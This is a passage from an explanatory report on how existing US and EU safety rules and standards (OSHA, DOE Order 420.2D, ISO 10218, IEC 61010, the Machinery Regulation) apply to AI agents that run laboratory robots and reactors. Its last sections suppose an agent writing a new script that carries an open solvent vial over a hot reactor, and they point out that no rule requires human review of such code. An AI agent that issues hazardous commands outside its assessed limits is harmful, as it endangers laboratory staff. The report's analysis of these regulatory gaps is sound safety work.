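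OSHA's process-safety standard would suit an agent better because it requires employers to review most changes to chemicals, equipment and procedures before making them. But for flammable gases and liquids, it generally applies only to quantities of at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) in one place, and the example reactor holds about a kilogram of solvent. The threshold for some very toxic gases is about 45 kg, but most research groups keep less than that.

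The Department of Energy's accelerator safety order, Order 420.2D in its 2022 version, applies to the contractors that run its accelerator laboratories, such as Fermilab. They must analyse the hazards, set a safety envelope that operations must stay within, and check whether a proposed change goes beyond what they analysed. Giving an agent control of magnets for the first time seems like a change that a facility should check, but the order does not require a new check each time the agent chooses a setting inside the envelope.

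The Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI, could lead to more specific rules. The November 2025 executive order that started it gave the Secretary of Energy 240 days to review robotic laboratories capable of AI-directed experiments, along with the technical and operational standards they need. That deadline passed in July 2026. The programme does not appear to have published any requirement for how AI-run national laboratories must prevent physical harm, so the existing safety rules remain the main protection.

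### Standards for robots and laboratory equipment

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In Europe, a product that follows a standard officially listed under the Machinery Regulation is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. This gives standards much more influence than advice such as CISA's December 2025 guidance on AI.

ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, has separate parts for the robot and for the complete installation. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity, but only as far as it affects the robot's safety. Standards such as ISA/IEC 62443 cover broader network security.

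The standard also limits remote commands. When a technician takes local control of the arm with a handheld panel, no other source may start it moving. In the example laboratory, this should stop the agent from moving the arm while somebody adjusts the gripper. The agent could still send a bad command once the technician returns the arm to automatic mode. Because the standard is for industrial robots, a laboratory may need to ask its supplier whether the arm and the finished cell meet it.

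The IEC 61010 series applies more directly to the other equipment on the bench. Its general part covers electrical equipment for measurement, control and laboratory use, and other parts add rules for products such as heaters and centrifuges. The series deals with electric shock, fire, excessive heat, moving parts and escaping gas, and it requires equipment to stay safe after a single fault, so it is useful for checking an over-temperature cut-out. But the widely used third edition has no detailed requirements for network security or for an agent's remote commands, so a heater could pass its electrical tests and still accept a temperature setting from any computer on the network.

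### Who has to do what

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Design a safe device, protect its safety software, supply instructions, and under the CRA fix and report security flaws |
| Integrator | Assess hazards that arise when devices work together, fit guards and stops for the whole system, and declare that the finished machine complies |
| Laboratory | Assess the actual experiments, train staff, maintain the equipment, and control exposure to chemicals |

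The integrator's duties are the easiest to overlook, because many laboratories assemble their equipment gradually and never appoint an integrator. Each device's documents may be correct, but none will cover a robot arm that opens a hot reactor. The Machinery Regulation requires the risk assessment to include interactions between machines that work as a single system. It also requires that an emergency stop not create additional risks, which supports keeping the example reactor's cooling pump running after somebody presses the button.

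No one has a specific legal duty to find out how often the agent makes dangerous mistakes. An American employer must report a worker's death to OSHA within eight hours and a hospital admission within 24 hours, but the rule doesn't require the employer to say whether an AI agent sent the command. It also doesn't require employers to report near misses, such as a robot arm swinging through a doorway when no one is there.

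### Control code that changes every day

Suppose the integrator assessed the robot arm for carrying closed vials, and the agent later writes a script that has the arm carry an open vial of solvent over the hot reactor. The new script could start a fire, even though the laboratory has changed no hardware.

Under the Machinery Regulation, a digital change can be a "substantial modification", and whoever makes one takes on the manufacturer's duties. A change qualifies only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require either new protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. The open-vial script might not meet that last condition, because the laboratory could remove the danger by refusing to run it. The law may therefore not require a new assessment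 of the machine when someone introduces a dangerous new program.

The integrator could avoid assessing every script by assuming that the agent will eventually try every movement and setting the equipment allows. The assessment would then cover the limits of the cell, and guards and independent cut-outs would have to keep people safe whatever the agent does within them. This approach fits the regulation's requirement to assess foreseeable changes in a self-evolving machine's behaviour, whether or not the agent legally makes the arm one.

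It works less well for chemistry, because a movement that is safe with water may be dangerous with solvent. Workplace law requires the laboratory to assess that danger. But none of the rules described here specifies whether a person must read an agent's new code before it runs, or how often the laboratory must repeat its assessment when the code changes every night. OSHA requires a review of the chemical hygiene plan at least once a year, and an agent that writes one new program each night could write 365 between reviews.
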